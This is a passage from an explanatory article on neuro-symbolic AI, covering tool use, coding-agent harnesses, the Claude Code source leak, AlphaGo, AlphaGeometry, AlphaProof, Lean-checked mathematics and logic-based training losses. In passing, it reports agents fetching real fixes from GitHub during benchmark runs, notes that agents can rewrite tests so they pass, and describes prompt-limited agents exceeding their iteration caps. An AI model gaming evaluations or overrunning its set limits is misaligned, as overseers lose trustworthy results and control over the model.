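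### The same model with and without tools

Developers often publish scores for the same model in both conditions. The table lists Codex's results alongside figures that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published for later models. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many fields.

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools | Tools |
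|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (2022) | School word problems | 65.6% | 72.0% | Python |
| Codex (2022) | The same, with larger numbers | 23.1% | 61.2% | Python |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | AIME 2025 | 88.9% | 98.4% | Python |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | AIME 2025 | 95.0% | 100% | Code execution |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% | 45.8% | Search and code execution |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Humanity's Last Exam | 40% | 53% | Search, code execution and others |

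On the competition problems, Python now adds fewer points, mostly because models already score high without it. It still removed about six-sevenths of o3's errors. The test has only 30 problems, though, so Gemini's five-point gain amounts to one or two problems. The gain remains large when a task needs a lot of exact calculation, as with the long additions in *AI-rithmetic*.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret because the tools included web search. A model that looks up a fact has gained information, which is little evidence about whether it needs another kind of computation. Search can even supply the whole answer. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) discarded their early tests of coding agents with web access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

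A comparison from robotics shows a much bigger difference, but between separately built systems. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports a 2026 experiment by Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University, in which robots played Tower of Hanoi with blocks. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts, and the best purely neural system in 34%. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen in training, it succeeded in 78%, and the neural systems never finished. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Its designers built it for this kind of task, so the result is better evidence of the value of a suitable planner than of what a general-purpose model gains from tools.

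### Exact answers to the wrong problem

A solver's answer is only guaranteed to be correct for the problem it receives. If the network overlooks the word "immediately" in the puzzle and writes `d > b` instead of `d == b + 1`, two orders meet the conditions. The interpreter prints `1 2 3 4` first, so a program that stops at the first solution will put Cho between Ben and Dev. The interpreter reports no error because it has run the program correctly. A program that prints every solution would reveal that something is wrong, because the puzzle implies that there is only one.

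Suppose the network translates a problem faithfully with probability t and then reads the result correctly with probability r. If a wrong translation still leads to the right answer with probability g, overall accuracy is

$$A = t\,r + (1 - t)\,g$$

If wrong translations rarely produce right answers, accuracy cannot be much higher than t, the share of problems translated correctly, however good the solver is. Such lucky answers are common on yes-or-no questions. If g, the chance that a wrong translation still produces the right answer, is one half, a model that translates 80% of problems correctly and never misreads a result will score 90%, which overstates how well it translates.

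An early test with Cyc showed that a language model's translation into formal language can look correct and still contain serious errors. Doug Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense as formal rules, and it now has more than 25 million of them. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus described a test in which GPT-3 had to translate a question into Cyc's language, CycL, about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. According to Scientific American, the result at first amazed the Cyc team because it looked like proper CycL. On closer reading they found serious errors, including a statement that made the date the thing touching the object.

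Later models write formal languages much more fluently, but fluency can hide the same fault. In *Planetarium* (2025), Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues had models translate English descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. They checked each translation against a correct version, accepting equivalent wordings. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For about 70 of every 100 translations, a planner would therefore have returned a plan for the wrong problem. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so the proportions may have changed a great deal. The result still shows why counting error messages is a poor way to measure translation, because most of the mistakes would have produced none.

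Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that joining a symbolic engine to a network is pointless if the translation between them is bad. He wants a "conductor", a part that monitors the work and decides which method to use. Coding agents do some of this, because the model receives the results of running its program and can try again.

### How a coding agent works

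A coding agent is a language model inside a harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls tools and tracks the state of the work.

Say a user asks an agent to fix a program that shows the wrong date. The harness sends the model the request, general instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a command to run the program's tests. The harness checks that the command is allowed, runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may then use tools to read a file, change a line and rerun the tests, with one or more calls for each step. When it replies without a tool call, the harness shows the reply to the user and stops.

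Tests can expose a misunderstanding that a single run through an interpreter would miss. But they cover only what someone thought to test, and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them so that they pass.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenCode, an open-source agent, both use a plain while loop in which the model picks the next tool. Other harnesses leave fewer decisions to the model. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open agents and found designs ranging from a fixed sequence of stages to a tree search that tries several possible fixes and scores them. Seven of the 13 relied mainly on the simple loop.

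Much of the remaining code handles practical problems. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's agent keeps a long conversation within the model's context limit. The agent first cuts old tool output, then writes a structured summary of the session, and finally compresses the whole conversation and restores recently used files and active plans. It has more than 40 tools, each with its own permission check.

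### The dispute over Claude Code

These details became public by accident at the end of March 2026, when a routine update to Claude Code included a file that led to its full source code, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. The leak contained the harness but not the model's weights.

In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak proved Claude Code to be neuro-symbolic. He pointed to `print.ts`, which he called a 3,167-line kernel at the centre of the program, and described it as largely one big if–then conditional with 486 branch points, in the tradition of classical symbolic AI. He said Anthropic had written it this way because a language model alone is too erratic to trust with patterns that must be right. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling (larger models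 trained with more data and computing power).

`print.ts` does not fit this description well. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, the article that Marcus links to, gives the same figures but presents them as a sign of poor engineering. According to the article, the long function contains the agent's run loop, but also rate limits, logins to Amazon's cloud, plugin loading, switching between models and recovery from interruptions. The pattern matching that attracted most attention is in a different file, which searches users' messages for swear words to detect frustration. The centre of the program is also in another file, `query.ts`. 0xlumos's *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* traces every session, interactive or not, to a core loop there, and bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) calls that loop the heart of the system. `print.ts` appears to manage sessions that run without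 the interactive screen, which users start with the option `--print`.

Even if Marcus is wrong about the file, he could be right about the system, because the harness applies explicit rules to structured data, which is symbolic computation in the broad sense. But a classical expert system had rules about its subject, such as those linking symptoms to diseases. Most of a harness's rules are about running the session, such as whether a command needs permission or when a conversation has grown too long. They would be the same whether the user wanted to fix a date or design a database.

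A harness can nevertheless do more than pass messages. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which studied the source code of eleven systems, reports that Claude Code enforces a sequence of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, and limits which tools its helper agents may use. Such limits work better in code than in a prompt. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar loops, one with limits built into the surrounding software and one with limits stated only in the prompt to Claude Code. The first loop stayed within its limits. In the second, agents often exceeded theirs, and one ran for 67 iterations when the maximum was 30. This supports Marcus's point that developers should not leave every rule to a language model, although this rule only limits the number of iterations and contains no knowledge of programming.

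The tools are a better example of symbolic work on the problem itself. A compiler applies the rules of a programming language to the code, and an interpreter works out exactly what that code does. Marcus likewise argues that a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work.

Changing the model and the harness separately can test his claim about why Claude Code is better. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. One harness was Claude Code. Another, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a tool for running shell commands and doesn't manage long conversations. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest problems the weakest and strongest models solved in repeated runs.

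| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |

Inside Claude Code, the stronger model solved more than three times as many problems as the weaker one. Switching to the minimal harness made little difference to the stronger model's results and slightly improved the weaker model's. On a larger set of problems, the two harnesses differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which measured the length of tasks that agents can complete, likewise found that neither product beat METR's simpler harnesses with the two models it tried.

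Harnesses do matter in some conditions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the hardest problems in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), a model was limited to about 20,000 tokens of context, and shortening old tool results by fixed rules and intervening when work stalled raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, token use per solved problem varied by a factor of up to 40 between harnesses, while success rates for the same model differed by at most eight points.

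These results count against the idea that Claude Code's elaborate harness explains its success. They don't show that scaling explains it, since the models differ in their training as well as their size. They also don't test a network working alone, because every system in Liu and Han's comparison was a hybrid. Even mini-SWE-agent lets the model run any program on the computer.

Critics replied that Marcus was stretching the term "neuro-symbolic". They said if-then statements are ordinary programming, and that if using them were enough, a password check at login would make any chatbot neuro-symbolic. One compared it to giving a student a calculator and calling the result a neuro-symbolic brain. The stricter definitions of neuro-symbolic AI support their objection.

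Marcus answered that he was pleased by the field's move away from groupthink, not by the function itself, whose code he had called a mess. He counts code interpreters, tool use and symbolic harnesses as neuro-symbolic. In a later post on X, reproduced by the website traeai, he said Claude Code had 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and denied that it was a victory for pure language models. The line count is weak evidence, because it includes code for things like the interface and leaves out the model, whose behaviour comes from its weights. His broader definition is consistent, and Claude Code meets it. But so do mini-SWE-agent and every weaker model that can run a program, so the label cannot explain why some of these systems solve three times as many problems as others.

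## Neural search with a symbolic checker

In some hybrid systems, a separate search procedure decides what to try next, whereas in a coding agent the language model usually decides this after a test fails. A neural network proposes candidates, such as moves in a game, steps in a proof or changes to a program. Exact rules reject or score each one, and the search procedure uses the results to decide which to develop further. This repeats until the system finds a solution or runs out of time.

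### Choosing a move in Go

The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won a finished game. They don't show whether a move in the middle of a game is good, and no computer can play out every continuation. AlphaGo therefore used one neural network to give each legal move a prior, the probability that a strong player would choose it, and another to estimate who would win.

On each pass, the search follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, estimates that position's value, and updates the averages for all the moves on the path. At each position *s* along the way, it picks the move *a* with the highest total:

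$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the network's prior, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The sum under the root is the total number of tries for all moves from *s*. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, and the constant c sets its size. The bonus is larger for moves with a high prior, and each move's bonus shrinks as the search tries that move more often.

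Suppose there are only two legal moves, c is 1, and the search has made 100 tries from this position.

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.074 | 0.624 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.4 × 10 / 21 = 0.190 | 0.640 |

The search picks B, although A has the better average, because it has tried B much less. If neither average changes, it tries B three times before returning to A. With priors of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, it would have stayed with A. When its time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

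The original AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. The search usually ranks moves better than the network's priors do, so training shifts the priors towards the search's choices. It also shifts the value estimates towards the results of the games. The rules therefore supply a training signal as well as the legal moves. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol after eight hours of training.

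DeepMind also measured how well the network plays without search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's preferred move. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Yet the network alone was almost as strong as the early AlphaGo, rated 3,144, that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Training had built much of the benefit of search into the network's weights, though far from all of it.

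### Adding a point to a geometry problem

In geometry, exact rules can verify every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) pairs a language model with a deduction engine. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how the engine uses geometric and algebraic rules to derive everything that follows from the given facts. The engine cannot introduce new points, and many proofs need them. When the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests a point to add, and the engine starts deducing again.

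For example, a triangle ABC might have equal sides AB and AC. To prove that the angles at B and C are equal, the model might propose D, the midpoint of BC. The engine derives that BD equals DC and that the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. Since AB also equals AC, the triangles are congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal. The engine did all the reasoning after the model suggested the midpoint. A useless suggestion would have wasted time but could not have produced a false proof.

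The engine also made the training data. DeepMind generated random figures, had the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof needed. Some of those points did not appear in the statement of the fact, so they served as examples of useful constructions. This gave the model 100 million training examples without any human proofs.

*Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested partial versions of the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for school students. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) then tried a stronger symbolic baseline on the same problems. This baseline combined classic deduction techniques with Wu's method, which turns geometry into polynomial equations.

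| System | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for constructions | 18 |
| Wu's method with classic deduction, no network | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |

With the trained model, the system solved 11 more problems than its symbolic engine did alone, but only four more than the best purely symbolic system. Using GPT-4 to suggest constructions helped little, so the specialised training mattered. On these results, most of the system's ability comes from the symbolic part.

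The symbolic part also limits which problems the system can attempt. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended the formal language to cover 88% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The share of all problems solved rose from 54% to 84%. If the old system had solved the newly covered problems at the same rate as the others, the larger language alone would have raised its score to about 72%. The rest of the gain would then have come from a better language model, a faster engine and the sharing of results between search trees.

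### Proving theorems in Lean

AlphaGeometry's engine works only for geometry, while Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, covers mathematics in general. Google DeepMind (2024) built AlphaProof by combining a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method, using Lean in place of the rules of Go.

Suppose the system has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The network might propose induction. Lean then replaces the goal with two smaller ones that the system must prove, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. If the network proposes a step that does not apply, Lean returns an error. But Lean also accepts valid steps that cannot lead to a proof. For example, to prove that a number is at most 10, it is enough to prove that it is at most 5, and Lean allows this change of goal even if the number is 7. The network therefore has to estimate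 which valid steps are promising.

In training, AlphaProof received a reward for proofs that Lean accepted. It needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind trained another model to translate problems from ordinary language into formal statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting number of training problems at 80 million. A translation that didn't match the original problem could still be useful, since the system can practise on any formal statement.

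For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to learn during the test. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on those it proves until it can prove the original. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that increasing the search from two minutes to twelve hours on one of Google's AI chips raised the share of past Olympiad problems solved by roughly ten percentage points, and training on variants added about another fifteen.

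Better language models have made the elaborate search less important. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) tested Lean-based agents on open research problems. The best agent solved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. In a basic agent without the elaborate search, a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it and the model tries again. This agent solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. Both agents used Lean, so the comparison does not show how well the model would have done without a checker.

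### Improving programs by running them

Lean accepts or rejects a step, but many practical problems have better and worse answers. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for programs that score well. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring program. AlphaEvolve picks a promising program from its database, gives Gemini language models this program along with other good programs and their scores, and prompts them to write changes. It runs and scores each new version and adds the successful ones to the database. This resembles evolution, with the language models producing mutations and the scoring program selecting among them.

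AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The ordinary method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice, once within the other, takes 49. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The language models improved a program that searches for such methods by numerical optimisation, rather than writing the method directly. The evaluator ran the program to see how few multiplications it could reach.

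Novikov and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on two problems, matrix multiplication and sphere packing in 11 dimensions. Results got worse when the models always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, when the prompts contained less context, and when only a small language model proposed changes. They did not remove the evaluator, because the loop would have no basis for selecting programs without it.

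The reliability of a high score depends on what the evaluator measures. For sphere packing, the evaluator can check that no two spheres overlap. For a rule that assigns jobs to Google's data centres, it used a simulator, which only approximates their behaviour. Google has since put the rule into use and reports that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

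The Olympiad allows a rough comparison between systems built around a formal checker and language models that write proofs in ordinary prose. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems then took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

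OpenAI also built a prover for Lean, and its *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reports that the prover solved two problems adapted from the Olympiad. For the 2025 competition, OpenAI used an experimental model instead. Its developers said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that they had used general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, rather than formal verification tools. According to Scientific American, the model worked under the students' time limits without tools or the internet, and three former medallists graded its written proofs. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. A Google model that also reasoned in natural language got the same score.

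Formal systems improved over the same period. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, as another system that reached gold level on the 2025 problems. Aristotle combines tree search with an informal reasoning stage. Three other Lean systems each solved 11 or all 12 of the problems on the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

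By 2026 the Olympiad was too easy a test to distinguish the approaches. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports perfect scores for models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. In an informal test by the investor Deedy Das, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math also scored a perfect 42. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's prover translates a problem into Lean and develops the proof there. The other companies' systems are general language models.

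The prose results show that a system can solve Olympiad problems without a formal checker. We can't conclude from them that a checker is a handicap, because the language models of 2025 were also much better than those available to AlphaProof's developers a year earlier. Working in prose did remove one obstacle, the need to translate the problems into a formal language.

### New mathematics and formal proofs in 2026

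On research problems, OpenAI has usually found the proof first and checked it in Lean later. In August 2026 it announced ten new results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* places the Lean work after the manuscripts. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Translating the proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

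On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

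Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is weak evidence for the value of checking, because the three manuscripts shared one error and more than half of all the manuscripts had no code. A better reason to trust the checked manuscripts is that Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

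Xena counts about 38 cases, out of 290 with Lean code, in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, and it promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them. For these papers, at least, the argument came before a formal proof of the main theorem.

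Two other projects started from theorems that people had already proved. Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Lean version ran to 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the work until he had seen the code compile. His own computer had run out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

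Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Xena reports that the Lean file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that the statement depends on. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, but he considers the successful proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition would probably have made the statement false, and Lean would then have rejected every attempt to prove it.

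### What the checker contributes

These systems used exact checking at different stages.

| System | In training | During search | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules decided who won | Rules gave the legal moves | None |
| AlphaGeometry | Engine produced the examples | Engine derived every step | Proof already checked |
| AlphaProof | Lean determined the reward | Lean checked every step | Proof already checked |
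| AlphaEvolve | None for this purpose; it used existing models | Evaluator scored every program | Extra checks for some results |
| OpenAI at the 2025 Olympiad | No formal verification tools | None | Three former medallists graded the proofs |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes | Not disclosed | None reported | Lean |
| OpenAI's October 2026 results | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Lean, for some |

Imagining each system without its checker shows how much it depends on it. Without its symbolic engine, AlphaGeometry could suggest points but could not prove anything. Without Lean, AlphaProof would have no reward to learn from and no way to check which of its steps are valid. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI's agents already had the whole argument when the Lean work began, so without Lean the proof would have been intact but harder to trust.

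One reason for the difference may be how often the network is right. Suppose a proportion p of its attempts are correct, and a checker accepts all of these but also lets through a proportion f of the wrong ones. Then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,f}$$

An inexact checker, perhaps another language model, might let through 5% of wrong answers. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, about 2% of the answers it accepts will be correct. If nine in ten attempts are correct, 99.4% of the accepted answers will be. With an exact checker, every accepted answer is correct in both cases. An exact checker can therefore turn a network that is nearly always wrong into a reliable problem solver, given enough attempts, but it adds much less to a network that is usually right. This would explain why the earlier systems depended on exact checking during the search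 while later ones could leave it until the end.

The role of checking in training is harder to determine. OpenAI's Olympiad team did not use formal verification, but it may have used simpler exact checks. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its R1 model (2025) on mathematics problems by using fixed rules to compare its final answers with the correct ones, and on programming problems by running tests. A model trained this way can later work without the checker, as AlphaGo Zero's network could play without search, but an exact procedure has helped to set its weights. OpenAI did not say in its October announcement how it had trained the model, so those results cannot show whether a network could learn research mathematics without such checks.

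A formal proof can affect what AI systems can do next, even when it is only added at the end as a certificate. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents machine checking as the real guarantee for proofs that AI discovers, and formalises seven theorems from two AI-assisted papers. Such guarantees matter more when new results build on one another. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions depends on two other new results from the same release. OpenAI withdrew about 0.4% of its manuscripts within days. At that rate, if errors were independent, a theorem that relied on 100 new results would have about a one-in-three chance of depending on at least one that was wrong.

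## Training networks through logical rules

When Lean rejects a proof step, AlphaProof's network learns that the step was bad, but not how to improve it. A rule can give more detailed guidance if the network outputs probabilities. The probability that the outputs obey the rule then changes smoothly with the network's weights, so training can adjust each weight in the direction that raises that probability.

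### Learning digits from their sums

The standard example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network receives pairs of images labeled only with the sum of their two digits, and the programmer supplies the rule for addition.

For each image, the network outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. Write $p_1(i)$ for the probability that the first image shows i, and $p_2(j)$ for the probability that the second shows j. If the two readings are independent, the probability of a sum s is

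$$P(\text{sum}=s)=\sum_i p_1(i)\,p_2(s-i)$$

where i runs over the digits for which s − i is also a digit.

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, so the label is 8. A half-trained network gives the first image a probability of 0.5 of being a 3, 0.4 of being an 8 and 0.1 of being a 2. It gives the second 0.6 for a 5, 0.3 for a 6 and 0.1 for a 0. Three pairs add up to 8 (3 and 5, 8 and 0, 2 and 6), so the probability of the correct sum is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.37. The training error L is the negative logarithm of this, about 0.99, and it would be zero if the network gave the correct sum a probability of 1.

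The network computes its ten probabilities from ten scores, $z_0$ to $z_9$, and training changes the weights that produce those scores. For the first image, the gradient (how fast the error changes as a score rises) is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_1(i)-\frac{p_1(i)\,p_2(s-i)}{P(\text{sum}=s)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the first image shows i, given that the sum is s. Training raises the score of every digit that becomes more likely once the sum is known, and lowers the scores of the others.

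| First image shows | Network's probability | Probability given a sum of 8 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.81 | Up |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.11 | Down |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Slightly down |

The reading of the first image as an 8 loses the most probability because the second image would then have to be a 0, to which the network assigns a low probability. Training corrects the reading of the second image in the same way. In effect, the rule turns a label for the sum into an approximate label for each digit.

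An untrained network assigns about the same probability to every digit, so it can learn little from most sums. But a sum of 0 requires two zeros, and a sum of 18 requires two nines. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn to recognise ones from pairs that sum to 1, and then the other digits in turn.

### Programs, penalties and degrees of truth

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built this method into a programming language. The rule for the digit task takes one line:

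```prolog
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
```

It means that images X and Y have the sum Z if X shows a digit A, Y shows a digit B, and Z is A + B. A neural network supplies the probabilities for `digit`. In general, for an input x and a possible answer y, the system computes

$$P(y \mid x)=\sum_{c\,:\,c \text{ gives } y} p(c \mid x)$$

where c runs over all the combinations of symbols, here pairs of digits, that lead to y under the rules.

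For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary network to sort pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. It learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. A version that processed each image separately did better, but not as well as DeepProbLog. With a small change, the program could also use the digit classifier to add three-digit numbers, without any training on them. Accuracy fell somewhat because there were more digits to misread.

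DeepProbLog still needs its rules when it answers a question. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, used rules only during training. Their semantic loss is a penalty for outputs that are likely to break a rule α:

$$L^s(\alpha,p)=-\log\sum_{x\,\models\,\alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

The sum covers every assignment x of true (1) and false (0) that satisfies the rule, and $p_i$ is the network's probability that symbol i is true. In the earlier example about happiness, coffee and publications, the rule held with probability 0.76, so the penalty is −ln 0.76, or about 0.27. Training multiplies this penalty by a weight the developer chooses and adds the result to the usual error.

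In one test, a network had to find the shortest path across a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. Training with semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7% to 70%, and the share of completely correct answers from 6% to 29%. Accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 86% to 83%. The rule was applied only during training, so the finished system had no way to detect the 30% of outputs that were still not valid paths.

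Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, an approach known as fuzzy logic. In *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), each object is a list of numbers, and a predicate such as "is a friend of" is a function, often a neural network, that returns a degree of truth. Arithmetic then replaces the logical connectives. In one common version,

$$\neg a = 1-a,\qquad a\wedge b = ab,\qquad a\vee b = a+b-ab$$

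"For all" becomes a kind of average over the examples. Training minimises one minus the average truth of the rules.

On the coffee rule, these formulas also give 0.76. They differ from probability when a symbol appears more than once. "It is raining or it is not raining" is certain, but if "raining" has a value of 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Training would push the value of "raining" toward 0 or 1, although the sentence contains no information about the weather. Another fuzzy logic, which De Smet and De Raedt apply to the coffee rule, computes "or" by adding the values and capping the sum at 1. The earlier numbers add up to 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the rule counts as fully true and has no effect on training.

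In fuzzy logic, logically equivalent rules can give different penalties, and this can make a rule useless for training. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. One was fully true whatever the network's output, and the other stayed within 0.01 of fully true. Semantic loss avoids this problem because it always gives logically equivalent rules the same penalty.

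| | Computes | Approximation | Main cost | Rules needed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Probability of an answer | None, if the network's readings are independent | Adding up all combinations that give the answer | Yes |
| Semantic loss | Probability that the outputs obey a rule | None, on the same condition | Adding up all combinations that obey the rule | No |
| Logic tensor networks | Degree to which the rules are true | Degrees of truth replace true and false | One pass through each rule for every example | Yes, to choose the answer |

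### The cost of exact counting

DeepProbLog and semantic loss both depend on weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all the assignments that satisfy a formula. Two digits have only 100 possible combinations, but twenty have 10²⁰.

A program can often avoid listing every combination of symbols. To add twenty digits, it can keep a probability for each possible running total and update these as it reads each digit, which takes about 17,000 multiplications. Knowledge compilation aims to reduce the work similarly for any formula by rewriting it as a circuit in which every "and" joins parts with no symbols in common and every "or" joins alternatives that cannot both be true. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition then gives the probability in one pass through the circuit, and a second pass gives the gradients.

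However, the circuit itself can become enormous. The running total works because that one number is all the addition rule requires from the earlier digits. If each symbol is tied to many others, there may be no such summary. Weighted model counting is #P-complete in general, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether any assignment satisfies the formula, a problem that no known method solves efficiently in every case. On a sorting task in which the network only had to learn when to swap two numbers, Manhaeve and colleagues found that training took 11 seconds with lists of two numbers and 245 seconds with lists of six.

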